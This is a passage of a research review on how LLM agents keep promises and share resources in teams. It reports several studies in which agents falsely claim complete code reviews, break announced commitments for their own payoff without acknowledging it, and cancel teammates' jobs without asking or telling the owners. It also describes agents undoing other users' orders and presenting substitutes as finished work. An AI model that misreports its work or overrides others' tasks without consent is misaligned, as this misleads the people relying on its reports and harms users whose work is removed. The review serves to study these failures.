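### Promises an agent forgets

To keep a promise to act later, an agent must remember it at the right moment without being asked. Psychologists call this prospective memory. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested it with a simulated week in which an agent continues an activity while deciding whether any postponed task is due. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes the test as having 80 decision steps and requiring the agent to avoid acting too early. The best of eight models, GPT-5.4, scored 65.1 percent on a measure that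 combines how many due tasks an agent carries out with how many of its actions are correct.

An agent can fail to keep a promise that is still in its context window. *TriggerBench* (2026) found that models could retrieve a fact almost perfectly from 100,000 tokens of text when asked for it, but their ability to act on a stored intention unprompted declined sharply. An agent may therefore recite its promise correctly if a teammate asks about it, and still not act on it when the time comes.

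Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, measured forgetting in a setting closer to a team. An assistant in a simulated workplace chat has promised one person that it will do a task once a condition holds, such as booking a room when an agenda is final. Other people chat and ask the assistant small questions. In most versions, someone then tries to cancel the task. The condition comes true a few steps later in half of the episodes and about twenty steps later in the rest. Wei and colleagues ran 1,080 episodes with each of six models.

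The first column of figures comes from the control version, in which nobody cancels anything. The other columns cover cancellations by people who may or may not have the right to cancel.

| Model | Dropped although nobody cancelled | Dropped on the word of someone without the right to cancel | The same, with a written policy | Carried out after Alice cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 13% | 69% |
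| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 5% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 56% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 21% | 0% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 58% | 24% | 8% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 28% | 1% | 0% |

(All columns except the fourth are for episodes without a policy. The policy column also counts cancellations by Alice's manager, whose authority is unclear without one.)

The control figures somewhat overstate forgetting. One of the six kinds of job was to post an announcement, but Alice had left out the text, and some models asked for it instead of posting. This probably accounts for all of gpt-6.1-sol's 17 percent, which is one job in six, but it cannot account for all of Llama's 64 percent. In episodes where someone commented on the promise, the longer wait multiplied Llama's odds of dropping it by about 15. No other model showed such an effect, so a long stretch of unrelated chat clearly harms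 some agents but may not affect others.

### Promises an agent drops for a new plan

The chat experiment was designed mainly to find out whose messages make an agent change its plan. Wei and colleagues apply a rule from the philosophy of promising: only the person who received the promise can release the agent from it, unless that person or the operator's policy has authorised someone else to do so. Rank alone does not give anyone that right. If the agent has promised Alice that it will book a room and Bob writes "don't book the room", the agent should check with Alice.

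Without a policy, the larger models mostly did what Bob said. When he cancelled the booking directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped its promise to Alice in 89 percent of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83 percent, usually without asking her. Both were more careful when the message was less direct. When Bob only hinted that the room was unnecessary, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the booking in 22 percent of runs. Alice can't tell an agent that followed Bob's instruction from one that forgot, because either way the room isn't booked and nobody has told her.

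Some smaller models made the opposite error and carried out promises that Alice had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room anyway when the agenda was ready. Wei and colleagues interpret this as the models losing track of the promise's status, and a further test supports that interpretation. Reminding the agents who they owed the promise to did not reduce the error for most models, but a note that Alice had released them from it did. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then wrote to go ahead after all, five of the six models followed the colleague's message in 67 to 100 percent of runs.

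Wei and colleagues fixed most of the larger models' mistakes with a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise. They also gave five of the models a ledger for recording each promise and any change to it. Agents with the ledger but no policy recorded unauthorized cancellations in 42 to 85 percent of the relevant runs, then followed those records. With both, gpt-6-luna handled 83 percent of episodes correctly, compared with 49 percent with the policy alone.

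An agent can also change its plan because another action would give it a better result. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do in a game, then let it choose its action in private. In one game, each player catches up to five fish, and the lake collapses if the total exceeds three per player. If three players have each announced two fish, one of them can take three without doing any harm.

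The models broke their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases. They did so in 73 percent of opportunities where it benefited them without hurting the group, and in 38 percent where it benefited them at the group's expense. When they broke a promise, most models usually didn't acknowledge it in their reasoning. Shi and colleagues read this as unreflective pursuit of the payoff rather than deliberate deceit.

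This is weak evidence about promises between teammates. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models never decided to make them, and the prompt told each model to maximise its own payout. The games also end after one round, so nobody can respond to a broken promise. The 56.6 percent is an average over every possible combination of announcements, including ones that no sensible group would make. The results still show that announcing an action does little to constrain these models when their instructions reward something else. An agent that has promised a favour may therefore not do it if the favour conflicts with its own objective.

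### Work reported as done

In the constructor example, A's false report did more damage than silence would have. If A had stayed silent, its partner would have had a reason to ask about the second setting or add it.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false reports of this kind with 12 models and five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted into each model's context window, so an agent could read everything. They compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had opened, and counted a file as read if the record contained even one line unique to that file.

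By this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. In 53 percent of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have done a complete review, and in another 27 percent it didn't mention the gap. Some of the strongest models did this too. Claude Fable 5 read every file in 47 of 100 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of the other 53. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

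The agents here report to a user who assigned the whole job, so the test doesn't show how often they mislead a teammate who asked for a favour. But a false report can also spread through a team. According to Anthropic's own documentation, cited by Smyth and colleagues, the model Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents (agents it starts to do part of the work) without verifying them.

CooperBench makes it unusually hard for agents to check each other's reports, since neither can open the other's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suspect that this conflicts with the models' training, which teaches them to distrust what they can't verify. The distrust that should make an agent doubt false reports may then also make it ignore true ones. This remains a hypothesis. Giving agents better tools for sharing code may not be enough, since the later version of the paper lists trouble with version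 control, the standard software for sharing and combining code, among the main causes of failure.

### Whether larger teams break more promises

The only one of these studies to measure promise-breaking at different group sizes found no increase in larger groups. In Shi and colleagues' games, the models broke 56.7 percent of announcements with three players, 56.0 percent with four and 57.1 percent with five. Three simpler games with up to ten players showed no upward trend either. But each test involved only one model, which read a summary of the other players' announcements. It had no conversation to follow and no work to do in the meantime, so the games don't test for promises that fail because an agent forgets or has too much to read.

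Even if each agent is equally reliable in a team of any size, a larger team can suffer more from broken promises. Suppose an agent breaks any one promise with probability $b$, independently of the others, and the team's work depends on $k$ promises. The chance that the agents keep all of them is

$$(1-b)^k.$$

If agents break each promise independently with probability $b = 0.05$, the chance that they keep them all is 90 percent for two promises and 60 percent for ten. If every agent promises something to every other agent, a team of four makes 12 promises and keeps them all 54 percent of the time, while a team of ten makes 90 and keeps them all 1 percent of the time. Real teams are less fragile than this, because agents don't all depend on each other and can often work around a missing piece.

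Each promise may also become less reliable as a team grows. An agent in a larger team has more messages to read between making a promise and acting on it, and Llama's results in the chat experiment suggest that a long interval can be enough to make an agent fail to keep its promise. A larger team also has more people who might cancel a promise by saying "don't bother". Wei and colleagues varied the length of the conversation but not the number of people who could cancel a promise, so the second effect is untested.

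CooperBench comes closest to answering the question because it tests teams of two, three and four agents, but it compares team sizes only by whether the merged code worked. All 50 failures that the researchers traced to a cause came from pairs. Larger teams could do worse because agents break more promises, or because each agent has more of the others' plans to take into account, and failing to do so was already the most common problem in pairs. To separate these explanations, someone would have to check every promise in the larger teams' logs against the code written by the agent that made it.

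## Agents of different users sharing a budget, a calendar or an order

When agents draw on one limited resource, some users get less than they asked for, and somebody has to decide which ones. This doesn't happen in CooperBench, where the two features in a task can always coexist and neither agent has to give anything up. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested it with four resources: an overnight compute budget, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's calendar, and a group order or booking. Paliskara and colleagues point out that several people's agents can already add to one group cart on the delivery service DoorDash. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but struggle when they meet as peers with their own goals and no clear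 hierarchy.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Every scenario has several simulated users with separate requests. The coordinator receives all the requests, while each user in a peer-to-peer team has their own agent. A silent team is a peer-to-peer team whose agents don't exchange messages. For the compute budget and the merge queue, the researchers also ran a solo version, in which all the work belongs to one user.

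A coordinator has two advantages over a team. It reads every request in one history, so no agent has to pass anything on, and it can decide alone which request takes priority. If a coordinator outperforms a team, either advantage could be the reason.

The experiments cover 77 scenarios and up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement. The GPT models ran with a medium reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran without extended reasoning or with no setting requested. This makes differences between the two families hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect comparisons between arrangements of the same model.

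### A compute budget for one night

Groups of 4, 8 or 16 researchers have jobs ready to run overnight on a shared cluster, but its token budget is too small for all the jobs. In one scenario with four users, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million.

| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user told the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 | 72 million | Evidence for Monday's launch review, where every gap matters |
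| Viktor | 10 | 54 million | Needed for a paper, but the later runs add less |
| Omar | 40 | 72 million | Routine checks; drop as many as you need |
| Rosa | 2 | 90 million | Friday is fine too |

Nadia's agent starts with only her message. A dashboard shows it every job's owner, size and spending, but not the job's importance. Any agent can cancel any job, and the log records who canceled it.

The jobs start by themselves within about 25 minutes, and at their planned settings they take 900 minutes, nearly the whole night. An agent that does nothing therefore still spends the budget. Each worker (a unit of computing capacity) uses about 2,000 tokens a minute, so all the jobs together use

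$$(40+30+40+50)\times 2{,}000 = 320{,}000$$

tokens a minute. At that rate the budget runs out after a little over five hours, when most jobs are only about a third done and probably none has finished.

A sensible plan would keep all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, which need 99 million tokens, and cancel the other 47. Viktor's five most useful runs provide 82 percent of the value of all ten. Each hour the rest keep running uses 12.6 million tokens, enough for seven of Nadia's jobs.

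Much of this plan needs no negotiation, because Omar's and Rosa's agents can see on the dashboard that the budget is far too small, and their users have already told them to give way.

Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by dividing the total value of the finished jobs by the highest total value possible within the budget. The agents never see these values and have to infer priorities from what the users write. The table gives the average score over the scenarios.

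| Model | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Messages clearly helped, since the silent teams finished almost nothing of value. But the teams that could talk still scored less than half as much as their coordinator. Sonnet 5's coordinator missed two thirds of the possible value, so the task is difficult even without a team.

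The coordinator beat the team in all 22 scenarios with usable data for Opus 5, in 20 of 25 for Sonnet 5 and in 18 of 25 for Qwen3.8-max. The exact value of each job is somewhat arbitrary, but rescoring the runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the jobs in the same order of priority changed the number of scenarios the coordinator won by at most two.

### Fewer agents act in larger teams

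The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. An agent counts as acting if the log contains at least one action it attempted. Paliskara and colleagues store conversations separately from this log, so an agent that only sends messages probably counts as inactive.

The average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and rose slightly for GPT-5.6-sol, from 3.3 to 4.0, while the number of users quadrupled. Not every agent has to act. In the example, Nadia's agent could leave its jobs alone, and one agent could do all the cancelling. Low participation is a problem when it means nobody has cancelled the jobs the budget can't cover.

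The researchers used a regression to see what goes along with the lower scores of larger teams. In its full form, it predicts the score of a run as

$$\text{score}=a+b_8D_8+b_{16}D_{16}+c_1P+c_2S+c_3W,$$

where $D_8$ and $D_{16}$ mark teams of eight and sixteen, $P$ is the share of agents that ever act, $S$ is the minute of the first action, and $W$ is the share of tokens spent on jobs that never finished. They first fitted only the team sizes, then added $P$, $S$ and $W$ one at a time and finally all together. If $b_{16}$ moves towards zero when $W$ is added, for example, then the low scores of sixteen-agent teams go along with wasted spending. All three factors were associated with the lower scores, wasted spending most strongly.

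That association is strong partly because of how the score is calculated. Tokens spent on an unfinished job add nothing to the score, so a team that wastes most of its budget can hardly score well. The larger teams lost value through wasted spending, but that doesn't explain why nobody stopped the jobs. Late starts and low participation come closer to an explanation, though a regression can't establish that they caused the loss.

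Some of the delay may also come from the simulation. All agents share one clock, and an agent that waits for news can move it forward by up to 60 minutes at a time. With sixteen agents, a few such waits before the last agent's first turn could delay that turn by hours. A real team, whose agents run at the same time, would not have this problem.

Each team size also has its own scenarios (ten for four users, eight for eight users and seven for sixteen users). The jobs, priorities and budgets differ between scenarios, so part of the decline could come from harder scenarios. Better results were possible with eight and sixteen users, since the single-agent baselines outperformed the teams on the same scenarios. An experiment to isolate team size would have to divide one fixed set of jobs among four, eight and sixteen agents.

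The experiment also doesn't show whether larger teams sent more messages, because Paliskara and colleagues don't report messages by team size. They do report token use for MAMUBench, the benchmark they built from three of the environments. Peer-to-peer teams account for about 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens that Opus 5 uses across all arrangements in one pass through the benchmark's 74 scenarios, but this includes rereading long histories as well as new messages.

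### Polite agents and the value of a lead

Some models reduced the overload by shutting down their teammates' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled a teammate's job or cut it to zero workers between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, without asking or telling the owner. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. This makes sense when the budget can't cover all the jobs, but the owner may later find important work gone. A Claude model decided which takeovers lacked consent, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgments.

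Users' results were more even with Opus 5 than with Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. But dividing a budget equally may leave every job unfinished if each needs more than its share.

A team lead avoids the need for takeovers. Paliskara and colleagues added an agent with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other the agents kept their own controls and the lead advised them. Both versions raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, both versions beat the coordinator with four and eight users, but not with sixteen.

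The comparison with the coordinator favors the lead, though. Every lead had instructions to put the budget "where it does the most good per token", not to aim for equal shares, and to decide within fifteen minutes. The coordinator's request ended with "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done even better. The results for Sonnet 5 are also incomplete, because technical failures at the model's provider removed many runs. For one version of the advisory lead, only 26 of 160 runs with eight users remained.

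Still, the advisory version suggests that a lead doesn't need exclusive control. Paliskara and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that no agent in the ordinary teams takes responsibility for the shared budget. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar finding for teams that work on software and consulting proposals. Agents in those teams were less likely than single agents to check for safety problems affecting the whole system, and more likely to ignore problems or deflect responsibility for them. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, but a group chat didn't reliably help.

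### A lead can make things worse

In the merge queue scenario, agents face a similar conflict with less time to resolve it. Four users each want their agent to fix some buggy code and merge the fix before a release freeze. Each change must first pass automatic tests, which run on one or two shared machines that can't test all four in time. The agents talk by commenting on the changes or on a shared coordination page.

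Over three scenarios, peer-to-peer teams merged 81 percent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78 percent with Sonnet 5, compared with 92 and 93 percent for the coordinator. This gap is much smaller than the one for the compute budget. But for any two changes the peer-to-peer teams merged, the more valuable one went first only 19 to 49 percent of the time, no better than a random order. The queue is first-come, first-served, so an unimportant change that is ready early can take a machine that a more valuable one needs. The coordinators followed the order of value in 97 to 100 percent of cases.

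The hardest scenario has one machine and 105 minutes, but testing all four changes takes 130 minutes. It shows how much a remedy's effect depends on its details. The table gives the value of the merged changes as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Peer-to-peer team | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
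| Team with a written charter, no lead | 81 | 58 |
| Charter plus a rule for judging what is at stake | 100 | 59 |
| All agents know the priority order, no lead | 97 | 67 |
| The same, and the last change must stand down | 83 | 95 |
| Lead and agents know the priority order | 45 | 67 |
| The same, and the lead drops the last change at once | 95 | 96 |

Both models did worse with an unguided lead. Paliskara and colleagues don't identify the cause, but teams may have lost too much time waiting for decisions. The clock advances five minutes after each round of turns, so a team has only 21 rounds, and a question to the lead can easily use up one or two. Telling the lead the right order wasn't enough for Opus 5, whose score recovered only when the lead's first post also removed the last change from the release.

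Opus 5 did well when its agents were told the priority order, while Sonnet 5 also needed an explicit instruction to drop the last change. That instruction lowered Opus 5's score. The rows on stakes, priority order and dropped changes each rest on four or five runs, so differences between the better remedies could be chance. The difference between 45 and 95 percent for Opus 5's leads is less likely to be chance.

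The teams that beat the coordinator got their order from a release manager who had already decided what mattered most. The coordinator had a harder problem because it had to work this out from the users' messages. In a real project, somebody must know the right order and tell the agents before they start.

Under the charter, the agents were asked to treat the four changes as one release and agree on an order among themselves. With it, Opus 5 scored slightly above the coordinator in the hardest scenario, but 11 and 14 percentage points below in the other two. Sonnet 5 still scored below the coordinator in all three.

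### A clinic where messages sometimes hurt

In the clinic, between 17 and 52 agents, each acting for one caller, share a calendar that is already full. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to take another patient's routine slot, book that patient a new time and let them know. A case counts as a success if the urgent patient has an appointment by the deadline and the displaced patient has a new one.

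In one scenario, Dennis Ashfold takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and his chart says he needs a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with it. In the easier version, he calls and explains that a dentist has just given him such a medicine. In the harder version, he only asks to move next week's test. Just over an hour later, his daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and happens to mention his new medicine, so someone has to connect the two calls and act.

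The table gives success rates when the facts arrive in one call and when they are scattered over several.

| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: team | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
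| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

(The teams in the table are peer-to-peer teams.)

Scattering the facts lowered the success rate of GPT-5.6-terra's team by 45 percentage points, Sonnet 5's by 40 and GPT-5.6-sol's by 36. Opus 5's team did about equally badly whether or not the facts were scattered, so something other than missing information limited it.

The researchers selected scenarios in which Sonnet 5's coordinator could reach an 80 percent success rate. This ensured that one agent could do the task, but it also favours scenarios that suit a coordinator, which may explain some of the gap, particularly for Sonnet 5.

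For four of the five models, teams that couldn't send messages did at least as well as teams that could. On the runs that both teams completed, Opus 5 succeeded 81.0 percent of the time without messages and 69.5 percent with them. Qwen3.8-max succeeded 80.9 percent of the time without messages and 76.5 percent with them.

Silent agents in the clinic can still share information, because they write notes on patients' records and everyone sees the calendar. Messages therefore add less than they did with the compute budget. Sending a message also ends the agent's turn, so an agent that writes to a colleague before booking a patient may find the appointment gone by its next turn. The researchers didn't test whether this accounts for the difference.

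GPT-5.6-terra was the exception, with 63.4 percent for the silent team and 66.6 percent for the team with messages. A technical problem may explain part of this gap. The software permanently stopped any agent that gave five empty replies in a row, which happened in 118 of 120 silent runs. At least 63 urgent patients later called back an agent that had stopped, and none of them had an appointment by the deadline. They were about 3 percent of all urgent patients in those runs, so giving them all appointments in time would have removed most of the gap.

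### Knowing the facts without acting on them

A patient can miss an appointment because no agent ever has all the facts, or because an agent has them all but doesn't act on them. To tell these cases apart, Paliskara and colleagues checked what each agent had read in the runs where the facts were scattered.

Opus 5's teams missed the deadline for 1,034 of 4,180 urgent patients. For 80 percent of the patients who missed out, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run. For 57 percent, the agent handling the patient already had those facts when it took its last action. This second share works out to about 69 percent among patients who got a timely appointment, so having the facts seems to have made only a modest difference to whether Opus 5 booked a patient in time.

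Sonnet 5's teams often lacked information they needed. They failed to get 2,297 patients an appointment in time. At the last action, the agent had all the facts for only 38 percent of those patients, compared with about 86 percent of the patients who got an appointment in time.

The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 5 mostly booked the patient on a later day, which avoided moving anyone's appointment. Sonnet 5 mostly offered something other than an appointment, such as a place on the waiting list or advice to go to the emergency department. Both responses help the patient a little and can look like a finished task in the agent's report, but the patient still lacks the appointment they need.

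Firmer instructions fixed most of this. The best set told agents never to replace a same-day visit with an alternative, to act on information about a patient even if someone else had mentioned it, and to book before ending the call. Success across all 24 scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5. The coordinators, which did not have these instructions, reached 84.3 and 74.2 percent.

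For Opus 5, two other sets of rules with the same rule about same-day visits worked equally well. Sonnet 5 needed more than that rule. Its success rate was 82.9 percent when the researchers replaced the rule about acting on information from others with advice to search the calendar only once. This fits the earlier difference between the models, since Opus 5 mostly had to be firmer about booking, while Sonnet 5 also had to use what other callers said. However, the rules are specific to this clinic, and writing them required knowing how the agents were failing.

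### Orders placed before the messages are read

In the personal assistant environment, 4, 8 or 16 users share a restaurant reservation, a trip or a food order with a spending limit. One user makes a specific request that affects the others. In one scenario, Darius has coeliac disease and asks for two cheap gluten-free side dishes so that his three colleagues can have proper meals. With those sides, the order costs $91.90, ten cents below the limit. An agent that upgraded Darius to a gluten-free main course would leave too little money for someone else's meal.

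With Opus 5, the coordinator honoured the request in 88 percent of runs and the peer-to-peer team in 44 percent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 75 and 37 percent. Silent teams rarely honoured it.

In 94 to 99 percent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or made the booking. But the request was in that agent's history when it acted in only 47 to 67 percent of these runs. A message reaches an agent only after its current turn ends, and an agent can check the menu, fill the cart and order within one turn. In the message log, a request delayed this way looks as if it arrived in time.

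Agents also worked against each other's users. In 65 to 77 percent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one edit violated a user's request and left that user worse off, for example by removing a dish they wanted. One Sonnet 5 run had 519 such edits, which suggests that the agents kept undoing each other's changes. Opus 5 agents restored the request before ordering in 45 percent of the runs with such an edit. In more than half of the Claude runs, an agent also made a claim about a person that nothing it had read supported. Paliskara and colleagues don't show that the edits or the unsupported claims caused the failures.

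House rules helped only partly. They told agents, among other things, to consult everybody before ordering and to leave other users' items alone unless those users' agents agreed. The success rate rose to 58 percent for Opus 5 and 61 percent for Sonnet 5, still below the coordinators' rates. Even with the rules, more than 90 percent of the harmful edits to another user's items came before any message from that user's agent.

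The researchers also tested changes to the ordering software by repeating failed team runs. The table gives the percentage of repeated runs that honoured the request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 30.3 |
| Only a designated lead can place the order | 47.4 | 29.4 |
| No order while the agent has unread messages | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| The same, plus notes on items and each owner's approval | 78.9 | 72.0 |

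Many failed runs succeeded on a second attempt with no change (first row), which shows how much luck is involved. A designated lead made no difference here, probably because a lead can also order before it reads its messages. This lead had only the exclusive right to place the order, while the lead in the compute environment had instructions to set priorities.

Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages was far more effective, and it is the simplest of several possible inbox rules. But even when the request was in the ordering agent's history, the final order met it only 56 to 68 percent of the time.

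## Messages and interruptions in teams with one shared goal

The agents that Paliskara and colleagues tested served different users, so part of their difficulty was deciding whose request took priority. Teams that earn a single score don't have this conflict, but larger ones still lose time to waiting, interruptions and duplicated work. Some of this loss occurs even when the agents can't send messages.

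### Gathering resources for one team score

*COOP²* compares teams of three and six agents in MA-Crafter, a grid world where agents gather resources and make tools. Each team tries to collect a diamond and scores points for what it gathers on the way.

| Resource | Points | Agents needed | Tool each agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 1 | 1 | None |
| Stone | 10 | 1 | Wooden pickaxe |
| Coal | 25 | 2 | Wooden pickaxe |
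| Iron | 25 | 3 | Stone pickaxe |
| Diamond | 80 | 3 | Iron pickaxe |

One agent can gather wood and stone alone, but a diamond takes three agents with iron pickaxes, which require coal and iron. When a resource needs several agents, they must all stand next to it and collect it in the same step.

The game advances one step only when every agent has a plan. A run ends when it reaches a limit on steps or elapsed time, so thinking and talking use up time that the team could spend gathering. A message interrupts its recipient, which then decides whether to resume its plan or make a new one.

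The researchers tried three arrangements. In silent teams, each agent plans alone. In teams with a leader, the leader writes to all the others and waits for their replies before it plans. In a chain, the agents speak in a fixed order, each building on what earlier speakers said. The table gives average scores over five runs, with the score for three agents before the arrow and the score for six after it.

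| Model | Silent | Leader | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 809 → 691 | 267 → 230 | 182 → 35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 147 → 87 | 39 → 142 | 29 → 27 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 30 → 33 | 24 → 51 | 18 → 20 |

### A lower score without a single message

When GPT-5.4 agents worked without messages, teams of six scored about 15 percent less than teams of three, so messages can't have caused the drop. *COOP²* attributes it to agents competing for the same resources without coordinating. Even with a shared goal, two agents can walk to the same tree and only one of them gets anything from it.

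The evidence for a drop is weak, though. The standard deviations were 406 points with three agents and 304 with six, so the 118-point difference is about half its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Scores for GPT-5.4-mini's silent teams fell 41 percent, with even more variation relative to the score, and scores for Llama's didn't fall.

If the drop is real, waiting may explain it better than competition. The team of six GPT-5.4 agents scored more per step than the team of three (9.9 points versus 8.2), but completed only 68 steps instead of 100. The average agent in the larger team spent about 8 percent less time deciding on each step (total decision time divided by the number of agents and steps), so the rest of the time was probably spent waiting for the slowest agent.

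Suppose each agent has a 10 percent chance of taking unusually long over a step. At least one agent then holds up the team in

$$1-0.9^3 \approx 27\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

of steps, for three and six agents respectively. This cost comes from a world that stops until everyone is ready. It would be smaller in a setting where agents can carry on while a teammate is still thinking.

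### What the messages cost

Teams with a leader completed 16 to 33 percent fewer steps with six agents than with three, about the same drop as in silent teams. Chain teams completed 52 to 63 percent fewer, probably because the game can't advance until every agent has had its turn to speak.

| Model and arrangement | Messages | Interruptions | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, leader | 37 → 58 | 19 → 36 | 68 → 46 |
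| GPT-5.4, chain | 27 → 37 | 22 → 31 | 54 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, leader | 88 → 127 | 35 → 61 | 88 → 63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, chain | 57 → 75 | 48 → 61 | 62 → 23 |
| Llama-4-Scout, leader | 50 → 115 | 14 → 43 | 59 → 50 |
| Llama-4-Scout, chain | 30 → 61 | 19 → 49 | 29 → 14 |

The figures in *COOP²* show messages nearly doubling only for Llama, although the paper says this happened in most settings. The GPT teams sent between 1.3 and 1.6 times as many messages with six agents as with three. These totals understate how much busier the agents became, because the larger teams sent their messages in fewer steps. In GPT-5.4's chain, the rate rose from 0.16 to 0.29 messages per agent per step, while with a leader it rose only from 0.18 to 0.21.

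Reading and answering messages also took time. With six agents and a leader, GPT-5.4 teams that exchanged messages spent 52 percent more time on decisions than silent GPT-5.4 teams. The increase was 25 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, while Llama teams that exchanged messages spent about 3 percent less time than silent ones.

Talking did improve the agents' plans. In GPT-5.4's six-agent chain, no attempt to collect a resource failed for lack of the right tool, whereas its silent teams fell short of this requirement by 17 percent on average. But the chain completed only 21 steps, too few to bring most of the points within reach, because the most valuable resources come last, after a long sequence of tools. Run records also show that agents in a chain tended to follow earlier speakers, which made them slower to move on to new resources.

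More messages also make it harder for an agent to know when to act. *s³* explains this by counting the possible states of an inbox. An agent in a team of $n$ may have heard from any subset of its $n-1$ teammates, which gives

$$2^{\,n-1}$$

possibilities. That is 4 for a team of three and 32 for a team of six. An agent can't learn a separate response to each state, so it needs a general rule, such as waiting until it has heard from every teammate. The rule depends on the size of the team, and an agent that learned to act after two messages will act too early in a team of six.

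### Where a leader helped

With six agents, a leader raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 63 percent over the silent team and Llama's by 56 percent. Llama's gain is more reliable because its scores varied little between runs. With three agents, a leader lowered both models' scores. One possible reason is that six agents can form two groups large enough to collect iron, and a leader can tell them how to split up, but the runs don't establish this.

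GPT-5.4 lost about two thirds of its score under a leader at both team sizes. A model that already plans well has less to gain from instructions and still loses time to them. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version of their study of agent teams, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across six benchmarks. A single agent's score most reliably predicted whether a team would help, and above a certain score, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. They call this threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

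Whether communication helps seems to depend on how well the model does alone on the particular task. In CUBE, the second environment in *COOP²*, agents push blocks to one side of a grid, and the heavier blocks need two or three agents pushing together. GPT-5.4's team of six scored 1 point when silent and 6 with a leader. GPT-5.4-mini scored 3 points when silent and none with a leader, despite 126 messages and 97 interruptions. The CUBE scores are weak evidence because they have no measure of variation and appear to come from single runs.

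### Twenty coding tasks, assigned or claimed

Mieczkowski and colleagues separated the limits of the task from the cost of organising the work. They gave teams of one to five agents twenty small programming tasks, each consisting of one function to write. The functions together made up a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a program for drawing graphics. Three versions differed in how many tasks had to happen in order:

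- In the parallel version, two tasks formed a chain and eighteen were independent.
- In the mixed version, ten formed a chain and ten were independent.
- In the serial version, sixteen formed a chain and four were independent.

Amdahl's law gives the largest possible speedup for each. With five agents and 90 percent of the work independent, it is

$$S=\frac{1}{0.1+0.9/5}\approx 3.6.$$

The same formula gives 1.7 for the mixed version and 1.2 for the serial one. A team of five that takes nearly as long as one agent on the serial tasks may therefore have no coordination problem.

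In the first experiment, software assigned every task before work began and gave each chain to a single agent. Speedups followed the predicted order, with the largest gains on parallel tasks. On those tasks, teams using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell significantly short of the limit, but teams using Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not.

In the second experiment, the agents claimed tasks themselves. The median speedup over all runs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organising team took about 14 percent longer than one agent. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents tried to edit the same file at the same time, rewrote files that a teammate had finished, or started a task before the work it depended on existed.

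The real gap is probably larger, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds and left out those that still didn't finish. Only self-organising teams hit the limit, and they needed 60 repeats with GPT-5.2, 26 with Claude and 5 with Gemini. The agents marked their own tasks as complete, and the software didn't check whether the tests passed, so some of the fast runs in either experiment may have produced faulty code.

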